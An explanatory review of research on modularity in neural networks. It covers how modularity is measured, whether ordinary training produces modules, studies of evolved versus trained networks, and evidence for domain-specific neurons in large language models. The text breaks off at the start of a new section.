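# Modularity in Neural Networks: Whether Learning Produces It, What Wiring Costs Do, and What It Means for Generalisation

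## What is a modular neural network, and how is modularity measured?

A neural network is a computer model that turns inputs, such as the pixels of an image, into outputs, such as a label. It consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a nonlinear rule to the total (replacing any negative total with zero, for example) and passes the result on. In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers and signals run one way, from input to output. In a recurrent network, the units also feed back into each other over time.

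Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes all the changes at once and repeats this, often millions of times. Engineers often add a penalty to the loss, a practice called regularisation. An L1 penalty grows with the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty grows with their squares.

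A neural network is modular when its units fall into groups, called modules, that each handle one part of the task largely on their own. Researchers want such networks because an engineer could study or repair one module without disturbing the rest, and because specialised modules might be reused in new combinations. However, researchers have found it hard to agree on a definition of modularity. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compared it to beauty in art, which people value but cannot define.

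Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network to take in four numbers and output four numbers, each depending only on the matching input. The obvious design is modular, with four small networks side by side and no connections between them. But the task does not force a fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next, to adopt that design.

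A neural network can be modular in its connections or in what its units do. Structural modularity means dense links within groups and few between them, and researchers can look for it in the weights alone. Functional modularity means that different groups of units matter for different tasks, and researchers can detect it only by running the network. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* makes the same distinction for brains, where anatomists can trace which regions connect long before anyone knows what each group of neurons does.

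Modules also differ in origin. Engineers design some of them. In a mixture of experts, for example, they build many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to a few of them. Emergent modularity appears during training in a network whose designers drew no module boundaries. Researchers disagree about whether it appears often, and why, and the answer depends heavily on how modularity is measured.

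### Scoring the connections

Researchers measure structural modularity by first turning the network into a graph. Its nodes are the units and its links are the connections. Each link's strength is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a strong negative connection counts as much as a strong positive one. The graph contains no information about the data or how active the units are.

One might then look for the division into groups that cuts the fewest links. That fails at once, because putting every unit into a single group cuts none. The repair, as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains it, is to look for fewer links between groups than chance would give. This is the idea behind the modularity score Q, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced as a gauge of how well a network divides. In its general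 form,

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between units $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of all links at unit $i$ (its degree), and $m$ is the total strength of all links in the network. The last factor is 1 when the two units share a group and 0 otherwise. The term $k_ik_j/2m$ is the link strength expected by chance. If we cut every link in half and rejoined the loose ends at random, each of unit $i$'s $k_i$ ends would meet one of unit $j$'s with probability of about $k_j/2m$.

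The formula is easier to use when summed group by group, as Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, write it:

$$Q=\sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

with $L$ the number of links in the network, $l_s$ the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ the sum of the degrees in that group.

A network of six units that form two triangles, with one link joining a corner of each, has 7 links. Each triangle has 3 links inside it, and its units have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, and dividing the network into the two triangles gives Q = 0.357. If one group is instead a single corner without the connecting link, and the other group is the remaining five units, Q falls to −0.04.

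Q is calculated for one division of a network into groups, and the network's score is the highest Q of any division. Checking every division is feasible only for tiny networks, so a common shortcut, the Louvain algorithm, moves units between groups for as long as Q keeps rising. With $g$ groups of equal size, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/$g$. The limit for two groups is therefore 0.5, which makes 0.357 fairly high.

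The other common score is the normalised cut, or n-cut. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, define it as

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{s}\frac{W(X_s,\bar{X}_s)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_s)}$$

where $W(X_s,\bar{X}_s)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $s$ and $\mathrm{vol}(X_s)$ is the sum of the degrees in it. In the two triangles one link leaves each group and each group's degrees sum to 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286. Each fraction has a plain meaning, which von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, proves: it is the chance that a walker who follows links at random leaves the group at the next step. A low n-cut therefore goes with a high Q. When $k$ groups have equal total degree, Q is exactly 1 − (1 + n-cut)/$k$, and here that gives 0.357 again.

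The n-cut can be misleading when the groups differ greatly in size. Filan and colleagues sometimes got values near zero because a few units had become disconnected from an otherwise interconnected network. They trained those networks again from scratch, since the score reflected those few units rather than the rest of the network.

Both scores need somebody to propose the groups, or at least their number. The graph Laplacian can be used to count the modules first. If every unit is given a number, each link has a penalty equal to its strength times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. The total penalty is zero only if the numbers agree along every link, and so are constant within each connected part of the graph. If the graph consists of two separate triangles, two independent assignments have zero total penalty, one with 1 on the first triangle and 0 on the second,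 and the other with the reverse.

The Laplacian is the matrix with each node's degree (its total link strength) on the diagonal, minus the matrix of link strengths. If each node is assigned a number, the Laplacian gives the sum, over all links, of the link's strength times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. Its eigenvalues are the values of this sum for a set of independent patterns of numbers. The sum is zero only when linked nodes have the same number, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected parts. The usual normalised version divides by the degrees and keeps this property.

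Real modules almost always have some links between them, which turn all but one of the zeros into small positive numbers. Two separate triangles have the normalised eigenvalues 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Joining them with one link changes these to 0, 0.205, 1.167, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.629. A rule of thumb is to count the eigenvalues that come before the largest jump, which here gives two modules.

Qian and colleagues apply this rule to each layer, linking units that draw on similar inputs. In their four-part task, a modular layer should have four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1. The rule works well when groups are distinct, but von Luxburg warns that when they overlap, the jump between eigenvalues becomes less clear and the number of groups becomes ambiguous.

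### Scoring what the units do

The most direct functional test is ablation, which means switching off some units and seeing which abilities suffer. An experimenter can set a unit's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it takes on a slightly different input. Setting units to zero can push a network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and everything may then break for reasons unrelated to what those units do. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, mainly use the third method. For the sum 86 + 15, they insert the values the same units take on 86 + 16, so the units still carry a normal signal, but for the wrong problem.

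Damage that harms one skill and spares another is weak evidence of separate modules, because the harmed skill may just be more fragile. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region harms skill A but spares skill B, and damage to another region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) adopt that standard for artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

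Large networks have too many units to ablate one at a time, so Han and colleagues estimate each unit's importance with attribution patching. This method multiplies the change in the unit's activity between the two versions of a problem by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activity. This is a linear approximation, so they then ablate the units with the highest estimated importance.

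A ranking of this kind also allows an overlap test, which counts how many units are in the top 0.1% for both of two tasks. Random lists of that size would share about one in every 2,000 of the distinct units in the two lists combined, so even a modest overlap can be far above chance.

Learned weight masks do the same for individual connections. The method of Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, goes as follows:

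1. Train a network on the full job, such as adding and multiplying, and then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a probability of staying in the network, at first 0.9.
3. Run the network on addition problems only, with weights dropping in and out according to those probabilities, and let gradient descent adjust the probabilities. A penalty pushes them down, so that a weight survives only if addition needs it.
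4. Keep the weights whose probability ends above one half. They are the addition module.

The mask can only keep or remove each weight. If it could scale weights, training it might build a new skill instead of finding one the network already has. The addition mask can also be inverted, removing only the weights that addition needs, to test whether the network can still multiply.

Csordás and colleagues measure the overlap between two masks in two ways. Intersection over union divides the number of shared weights by the number in either mask. Intersection over minimum divides the same number by the size of the smaller mask. If addition needs 100 weights and all of them are among the 400 that multiplication needs, the first measure is 0.25 and the second is 1, which means the addition module lies entirely within the multiplication module.

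Low overlap is desirable only when the operations differ. A network that computes both a + b and c + d should use the same weights for both sums, and if it uses separate weights, it has learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues therefore score specialisation and reuse separately.

Other researchers group units by how similarly they behave, without intervening on the network. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes Q for a recurrent network's weights and again for the correlations between its units' activities, giving structural and functional scores on the same scale. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) finds that grouping units by upstream similarity (what they respond to) consistently gives different groups from grouping them by downstream similarity (what they affect).

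### Why a score needs a baseline

A random network can have high modularity even though it was built without modules. Guimerà and colleagues showed this for graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link. For 200 nodes with about four links each, their formulas give a best Q of about 0.5, well above the 0.357 of the two triangles. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some division will capture clusters of links that formed by chance. In their example, the best division has seven groups with about 36 internal links each, compared with 8 per group in a random division.

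As a remedy, *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes randomly rewiring the network's links many times, finding the highest Q of each rewired copy, and reporting how many standard deviations the real network's highest Q lies above their average. This comparison still requires some care, since the highest Q values of random networks do not follow a bell curve.

Filan and colleagues adapt the remedy to neural networks by shuffling the weights within each layer. They make 50 shuffled copies, compute the n-cut of each, and call a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than expected from those copies. They shuffle the weights because a network is easier to divide when it has a few strong weights among many weak ones, or many weights of exactly zero, even if those weights are placed at random. Comparing a trained network with shuffled copies removes this effect and leaves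 only the arrangement of the weights, so it is a more demanding test than comparing it with the untrained network, which also picks up the effect.

Functional scores need controls too. A mask can uncover a sub-network that performs a task even in a network with random weights, so Béna and Goodman checked that their masks did much better on trained networks. Han and colleagues also ran their overlap analysis on GPT-2, an older language model that cannot solve their reasoning problems. Any division that appeared there would have to come from something simpler than reasoning, such as differences in vocabulary between kinds of problem.

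### When structure and function disagree

Béna and Goodman tested whether structural modularity produces functional modularity. They connected two recurrent sub-networks of 100 units each and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The whole network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The sub-networks therefore needed to share only one bit, whether a digit was odd or even. The number of connections between them ranged from one to all 10,000 in each direction.

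They then measured specialisation in three ways: with weight masks, with correlations in activity, and by retraining a small readout to test which digit could be identified from each half. All three measures rose as the connections between the halves became fewer, but the readout and the correlations began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained. At Q = 0.35, which by their formula leaves about 1,800 connections in each direction, the halves showed little or no specialisation. A likely reason is that the task requires only one bit to pass between the halves, so a limit of 1,800 connections does not encourage them to specialise. Either half could still receive information about the other's digit, and nothing in training discouraged this.

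This is one small network on one toy task, and the threshold would surely be different on another. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, where they trained image classifiers with an extra penalty that pushes the weights into separate clusters. The clusters formed, but the models were no more specialised by task than ordinary ones.

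A network can also keep two tasks separate when every unit serves both. Suppose that task 1 depends on a quantity x and task 2 on a quantity y, and that one unit carries x + y while another carries x − y. Silencing either unit harms both tasks, so a unit-by-unit test finds no modules. But the sum of the two units depends only on x and their difference only on y, so removing the sum from the network's activity would disable task 1 and leave task 2 intact. Saha and colleagues search for such divisions by rotating the space of activities, or stretching it within limits, before they ablate anything. In one set of recurrent networks, their index of double dissociation was 0.00 for single units, 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 when stretching was allowed.

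That is good evidence that the two computations are separable, but it is a weaker finding than separate groups of units, since an engineer could not extract either computation by removing part of the network. Whether researchers call a network modular often depends on which of these tests they ran.

### Two senses of "long-range", and the puzzle

"Long-range" has two unrelated meanings in this field. A long-range connection joins units that are far apart in space. The term applies to brains and to spatially embedded networks, where the designer gives every unit a position so that every connection has a length. Long-range connections usually run between modules. Long-range generalisation means giving right answers far from the training examples. Qian and colleagues drew their training inputs from between −2 and 2, so a network that is still right at 5 shows long-range generalisation. Compositional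 generalisation is the related ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar parts.

Generalisation needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a counting argument for this. Suppose there are 20 possible inputs, each with the answer 0 or 1, and the learner has seen the answers to 10 of them. There are 1,024 rules that fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, half of those rules give 0 and half give 1, so a learner with no preference among them can only guess.

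This also applies to large general-purpose networks. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) attributes their success to a mild built-in bias towards simple solutions, which suits natural data. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) takes the same theorems as a reason to build networks from specialised components. The theorems show that some bias is necessary, but whether modularity is the right one depends on whether the problems themselves are made up of parts.

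A network trained on a problem with separate parts, such as the four-function task, need not be modular itself. It can keep the four inputs in separate channels, or it can mix them in its early layers and separate them again in later ones. Both designs can fit the data equally well.

There are far more blended designs than modular ones. Qian and colleagues' network has three hidden layers of 32 units, which makes 2,304 weights. If each channel gets eight units per layer, a fully modular solution needs 1,728 weights to be zero. Almost any change to those zeros produces mixing, and the remaining weights can often adjust to compensate. Qian and colleagues call the modular solutions "vanishing subspaces" among all the solutions, and random weights have essentially no chance of being in one.

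Not every penalty leads training to a modular solution. Rotating the signals in a layer leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so an L2 penalty is no higher for a blended solution than for a separated one, and Qian and colleagues expect L2 to do little for modularity. If trained networks are still modular, something must favour the rare modular solutions over the common blended ones. That could be the sequence of tasks, a penalty on connections or their length, noise in the units, or a limit on how active the units can be.

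## Do networks trained in the ordinary way become modular?

Modular solutions are rare among all the solutions to a task, but gradient descent does not sample solutions at random, so it might still find them. The simplest check is to train networks without any design or penalty meant to produce modules, then measure how modular they are. Researchers have done this mostly with image classifiers. Their results seem contradictory, but much of the disagreement comes from comparing the trained networks with different baselines.

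### Connections are more modular than chance, but only slightly

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They then pruned each network, deleting the weakest weights in stages until 90% were gone, because pressure to save connections is a plausible cause of modules in biology. Before and after pruning, they split the network into 12 groups using an algorithm that searches for a low n-cut.

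An n-cut for 12 groups is hard to read on its own. Divided by 12, it gives the random walker's average chance of leaving its group at the next step. If the groups had nothing to do with the links, that chance would be 11/12, or 92%. For the digit networks, the figures work out as follows:

| Digit network | Chance of leaving the group | Same, in shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85–87% | – |
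| Trained | 84% | 85% |
| Trained and pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Trained with dropout and pruned | 70% | 77% |

Every trained network in these rows had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies, so the arrangement of the weights is not an accident. Pruning lowers the n-cut most, but it lowers it nearly as much in the shuffled copies, which are just as sparse. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step, widens the gap between the real network and its copies. This was surprising, because dropout discourages a unit from relying on a few others that might be off, which ought to blur the groups.

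The effect is small in absolute terms. Filan and colleagues' earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described such networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Even in the most modular networks in the table, the walker leaves its group seven times out of ten. If the 12 groups had equal total degree, Q would be about 0.22, compared with a maximum of 0.92 for 12 groups.

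The effect is also fragile. In the 2020 experiments, ten networks learned to classify small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) without dropout. Only one was easier to divide than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five were harder to divide than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were easier to divide than all their copies. These networks classified only about 42% of test images correctly, so the results may not apply to networks that learn the task well. Pruned digit networks trained with an L1 penalty were much harder to divide than their shuffled copies, with an average n-cut of 10.06 against 2.72. A few strong weights scattered at random are easy to separate, and training had presumably arranged them into paths that join up across the whole network.

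Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, gave mixed results. Filan and colleagues trained and pruned 40 small ones on images of digits and clothing, and none was easier to divide into modules than all of its shuffled copies. VGG, a larger design, usually passed this test on CIFAR-10 when they combined dropout with pruning, but almost never otherwise.

They also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each was easier to divide than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. This is the paper's strongest statistical result, but for three of the six, the n-cut was only about 1% lower than the copies' average. ResNet-50, for example, scored 4.125 against 4.185. The copies varied so little that this gap of 0.06 was dozens of standard deviations wide, so the difference is real but tiny. Inception-V3 had a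 much lower n-cut than the others, at 2.9, but its designers had built it from parallel branches, and its shuffled copies also scored 2.9.

One of Filan and colleagues' controls is evidence against reading these clusters as parts of the task. They trained networks on 3,000 images of pure noise with random labels, a task that has no parts and can be learned only by memorising. The networks that memorised the labels came out about as modular as those trained on images of clothing, and all ten were more modular than all their shuffled copies. When the noise set had 60,000 images, too many to memorise, no network was more modular than all its shuffled copies. Clusters in the connections therefore accompany learning even when the task has no subtasks to separate.

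The task matters somewhat. Filan and colleagues trained networks to look at an image of two digits side by side and give the last digit of their sum, a task that splits naturally into reading each half of the image. Pruned networks had an n-cut 0.72 below their shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 when both halves always showed the same digit. With clothing images, the corresponding gaps were closer, at 0.41 and 0.35.

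### Networks separate functions, but they also duplicate them

Weight masks, which find the connections that a particular task needs, reveal much more separation. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input selecting the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers, which both operations must use, and less in the hidden layers between them. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

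They then tested whether networks reuse weights, with two sums, a + b and c + d. To let a feedforward network use the same weights for both sums, they fed it one pair at a time and set the other pair's inputs to zero. It still used largely separate weights. When they removed every weight that the first sum needed, accuracy on the first sum fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. With an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, accuracy after the removal was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second.

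These are excellent modules in terms of function, but the network has learned addition twice. Each adder learned only from its own half of the data, and improving one would not improve the other. Csordás and colleagues concluded from comparing the two experiments that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike.

Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on a sequence of tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels of the digit images in a different way. A network could in principle unscramble the image in its first layer and reuse all its later layers, and the researchers reset the first layer for each task to make this easy. The networks still used mostly fresh weights for each task, and shared weights between tasks only once the free ones had run out.

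They argue that reuse requires routing. To send c and d through the adder that already handles a and b, the earlier layers have to deliver them in exactly the format the adder takes, and the answer then has to go to a different output. In a standard network the same weights do both the routing and the calculating, and nothing in training favours keeping the two apart, so learning a second adder is easier.

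Specialised weights appeared in ordinary image classifiers too. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on all the CIFAR-10 classes except one, and the mask removed the weights that only the missing class needed. Accuracy fell sharply on that class but hardly changed on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

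Csordás and colleagues found specialised weights even where one rule should have covered every case. They used a test called SCAN, in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Starting with networks that could already do the whole task, they trained a mask to select the weights needed for a subset of commands that included "jump" but not its combinations with other words. The remaining weights handled those combinations badly, so some of the removed weights must have served particular combinations, even though the same rules applied to all of them.

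Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable result in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. They trained a single convolutional network to recognise both faces and objects, and it developed largely separate sets of filters for the two tasks. Switching off the filters that mattered most for faces damaged face recognition much more than object recognition, and switching off those that mattered most for objects did the opposite, a double dissociation. Other categories also separated, to varying degrees. Networks trained only on objects were poor at faces and vice versa, so the two tasks probably call for different features, and a network would gain little by sharing filters between them. In the double adder, by contrast, the two tasks are identical, so sharing would have had no drawback.

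### Training for separate clusters

Golechha and colleagues describe ordinary networks as highly enmeshed, which sounds like a flat contradiction of Filan and colleagues. Their measure, clusterability, is the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside clusters:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

When Golechha and colleagues split a layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into two clusters, it scored 0.6, where random clusters would score 0.5. Even 0.6 may overstate the network's modularity, because an algorithm that searches for good clusters will find some that beat 0.5 in a layer of random weights. This doesn't contradict the work of Filan and colleagues, who asked only whether trained networks are more modular than chance. Trained networks are slightly more modular than chance, but not modular enough to study one cluster at a time,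 which is what Golechha and colleagues asked about.

Golechha and colleagues then trained for separability directly. They assigned units to four clusters, simply cutting each layer into equal blocks, and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\lambda C$$

so that any weight running between clusters raised the loss. The coefficient λ sets how much this counts against accuracy. Squaring means that a strong weight between clusters costs far more than several weak ones. The clustered CIFAR-10 network still scored above 95% on each label.

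Clustering also shrank the network's circuits. To find the circuit for a label such as "truck", Golechha and colleagues repeatedly deleted connections that made no difference to that label, then counted the remaining parameters. The ordinary network's circuits were on average 61% larger than the clustered network's. The weights the penalty removed cannot explain this on their own, because only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters ran between clusters. The circuits probably shrank because each unit in an ordinary layer receives input from every cluster, so a circuit that needs one unit must also keep parts of all those clusters. Without the links between clusters, the circuit can leave out the parts that fed it only through those links.

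Clustering did not increase specialisation. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups of units in the ordinary network also specialised by label. The lack of an increase is unsurprising because the loss depends only on which weights are large, not on labels or subtasks. A network can satisfy it perfectly while spreading every job over all four blocks. The blocks were also arbitrary, so their boundaries need not have matched any division in the task. Golechha and colleagues suspect that they looked for specialisation at the wrong scale. They may be right, but a penalty on weights alone does not seem enough to determine what each cluster does.

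Filan and colleagues found a gentler way to get clusters. They gave each hidden unit one of ten tags at the start, weakened the connections between different tags, strengthened those within a tag, and then trained as usual. After pruning, digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffled copies, with no loss of accuracy. Much more modular solutions therefore existed, but ordinary training, which starts from different weights, did not find them.

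### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against ordinary training in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by picking the ones they liked. Each picture comes from a small network that takes in the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated and combined the networks behind the chosen pictures. The setting is artificial, but every hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so a researcher can see what each unit does as a picture.

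One of the evolved networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues took its architecture, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two final pictures look identical, but the networks represent them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing a single weight might open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, left-right symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any single weight distorts the picture.

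Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network holds one idea in several disconnected copies, such as a left half and a right half of the skull, much like the two adders. It is entangled because things that should be independent interfere with each other, which is the opposite of modularity. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem and that it makes them generalise worse where data is scarce.

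The trained network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues examined its features along alternative directions, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved skull still varied in sensible ways. They tried alternative directions because features that look disordered along one set of directions might be orderly along another, just as a sum and a difference can hide two separate quantities.

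A stronger objection is that the evolved network was bound to describe the skull neatly, because the skull exists only because a compact, symmetric network happened to draw it and people liked it. Gradient descent had to reproduce the finished picture, with no reason to prefer the original network's way of drawing it. Kumar and colleagues make the related point that symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th steps, long before there was a skull, and every descendant inherited it. They think this order of discovery matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, since the same kind of evolutionary algorithm also produces bloated networks when given a fixed target picture. They also concede that a network that draws one picture is a toy example, and that more data, a different architecture or pruning might change the result.

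Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested part of that concession. They kept the evolved network's special wiring, randomised the remaining weights and retrained, and the features came out partly symmetric. Then they tried to find good wiring without evolution. They trained a dense network, then repeatedly deleted one of each pair of units in the same layer with nearly identical activity and retrained. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features.

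To score the networks, they nudged each weight in turn and asked an AI model that can interpret images whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on all three test pictures, while removing duplicate units scored higher. So which connections remain matters more than how many. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and dropped quickly on either side. It is an imperfect proxy for modularity, because a weight that does little also passes.

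Do and colleagues also offer a theory, which extends the idea that blended solutions vastly outnumber modular ones. For a network with L layers of W units and a task with P parts, they bound the share of good solutions that are compositional, meaning built from the task's parts:

$$\rho\le\frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{P(L-1)}}$$

With four parts and three layers, the bound is about 1 in 10,000 at a width of 8 and below 1 in a million at a width of 32, which is a good reason to expect wide networks to be entangled. But Do and colleagues also say that nearly all good solutions are compositional at the ideal width and depth. If each of the four parts combines two inputs, that ideal is a width of 8 and three layers, where by their own formula at most 1 in 10,000 good solutions are compositional. The experiments are better evidence than the theory here.

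Pruning also failed when Do and colleagues applied it in the same way to one network trained on three pictures, and the tidy features disappeared. Kumar and colleagues had hoped that many examples might force a network to unify what the examples have in common. The result is not encouraging, but it is not a proper test of that idea, because three unrelated pictures share much less than many skulls would.

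Two of the original four researchers have since shown that gradient descent can do better with an added penalty. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second, small network alongside the main one to compress the main network's activity and then reconstruct it. They penalise the main network for whatever the small one cannot reconstruct. Memorised, irregular patterns are hard to compress, so the penalty favours regular ones. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed visibly more regular features.

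The penalty also sped up generalisation on division modulo 97, a task on which small networks typically memorise the training examples early and generalise only much later. With the penalty added to weight decay, a standard method of keeping weights small, the networks generalised in about a twelfth of the training steps they needed with weight decay alone. This weakens the idea that gradient descent is to blame, but it is less direct evidence about modules, because activity can be regular and easy to compress without different units doing different jobs.

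### The answer by each measure

Ordinary networks are barely modular in their connections. Large image classifiers are reliably more modular than shuffled copies of themselves, but often by only about 1%, and the most modular networks needed dropout and pruning. The weights or units that different jobs depend on can still be strongly separated, as with recognising faces and recognising objects, even when the wiring has no visible clusters. Ordinary networks are bad at learning a shared operation once and reusing it. For example, they learn the same addition twice, and they draw the two halves of a skull separately.

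## Do large language models organise themselves into modules?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. The networks in the last section learned one or two tasks at a time, but a language model has to learn grammar, arithmetic, programming and a good deal about how people and objects behave. If learning many tasks at once makes a network form modules, language models should be a good place to find them.

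Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Researchers call the hidden units of these feed-forward networks neurons. A model with tens of billions of parameters typically has more than a million neurons.

### Different kinds of problem rely on different neurons

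In the human brain, separate networks of regions handle language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic, reasoning about other people's thoughts, and reasoning about physical objects. Han and colleagues tested whether language models also use different neurons for these four kinds of work. They ran 46 tasks on six openly available models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), 9 tested physical reasoning (such as whether a rubber duck floats) and 9 tested social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition).

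Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. To find the neurons behind a task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching. For the task of matching a verb to its subject, the steps are:

1. Run the model on "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and record every neuron's activity at the last token before the answer.
2. Do the same for "The key on the table", which should continue with "is".
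3. Calculate each neuron's gradient, meaning how quickly the model's preference for "are" over "is" grows as that neuron's activity rises.
4. Multiply the neuron's change in activity between the two versions by its gradient, and add up the results over all the pairs in the task.

For one pair, neuron $i$ gets the score

$$a_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i\mathcal{L}$$

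where $z_i$ is its activity and $\nabla_i\mathcal{L}$ is its gradient. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is then 0.4. A neuron that responds to plurals but has no influence on the verb scores zero, and so does a neuron that influences the verb but responds equally to both sentences.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Two tasks from the same domain shared about 23% of their top neurons (an average intersection over union of 12.9%), while two tasks from different domains shared about 6% (an average of 3.0%). An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

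To test the neurons' effects by ablation, they took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and set those neurons to the values they would have had on the alternative version of the second problem. This lowered accuracy by 25.9% on average when both tasks came from the same domain, but by only 2.5% when they came from different domains. Language neurons were the most selective. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on all other tasks. The evidence was weakest for social neurons, where accuracy fell by 7.9% on other social tasks and 2.0% on the remaining tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

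This is evidence of functional modularity only, since Han and colleagues did not examine how the neurons connect. The four sets of neurons mostly sit in the same middle-to-late layers, although language neurons also appear early on. The match with the brain is also less direct than it sounds. Nobody has recorded brain activity on many of these tasks, so Han and colleagues assigned the tasks to domains using general knowledge of each brain network.

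Two controls test whether the method or the prompts create the pattern. The first was GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of language pairs, but for no more than 9% of pairs in any reasoning domain. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 does worse because it usually prefers the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning, so the prompts alone don't produce the full pattern in every model. But if GPT-2 treats the two versions alike, attribution patching has very little signal and might return noise whether or not GPT-2 has modules. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so its size, rather than its failure at the tasks, could explain why the kinds of reasoning hardly separated.

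The second control concerned word meaning, since tasks within a domain share vocabulary. Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways and grouped the tasks by each measure. The best measure used a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. Its groups scored 0.39 when compared with the four domains, about half the score for groups based on neuron overlap. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. But the extra overlap was only 0.14 standard deviations after adjusting for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 after adjusting for the cruder measures, so some of the pattern probably comes from what the prompts are about.

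### Is learning to predict text enough on its own?

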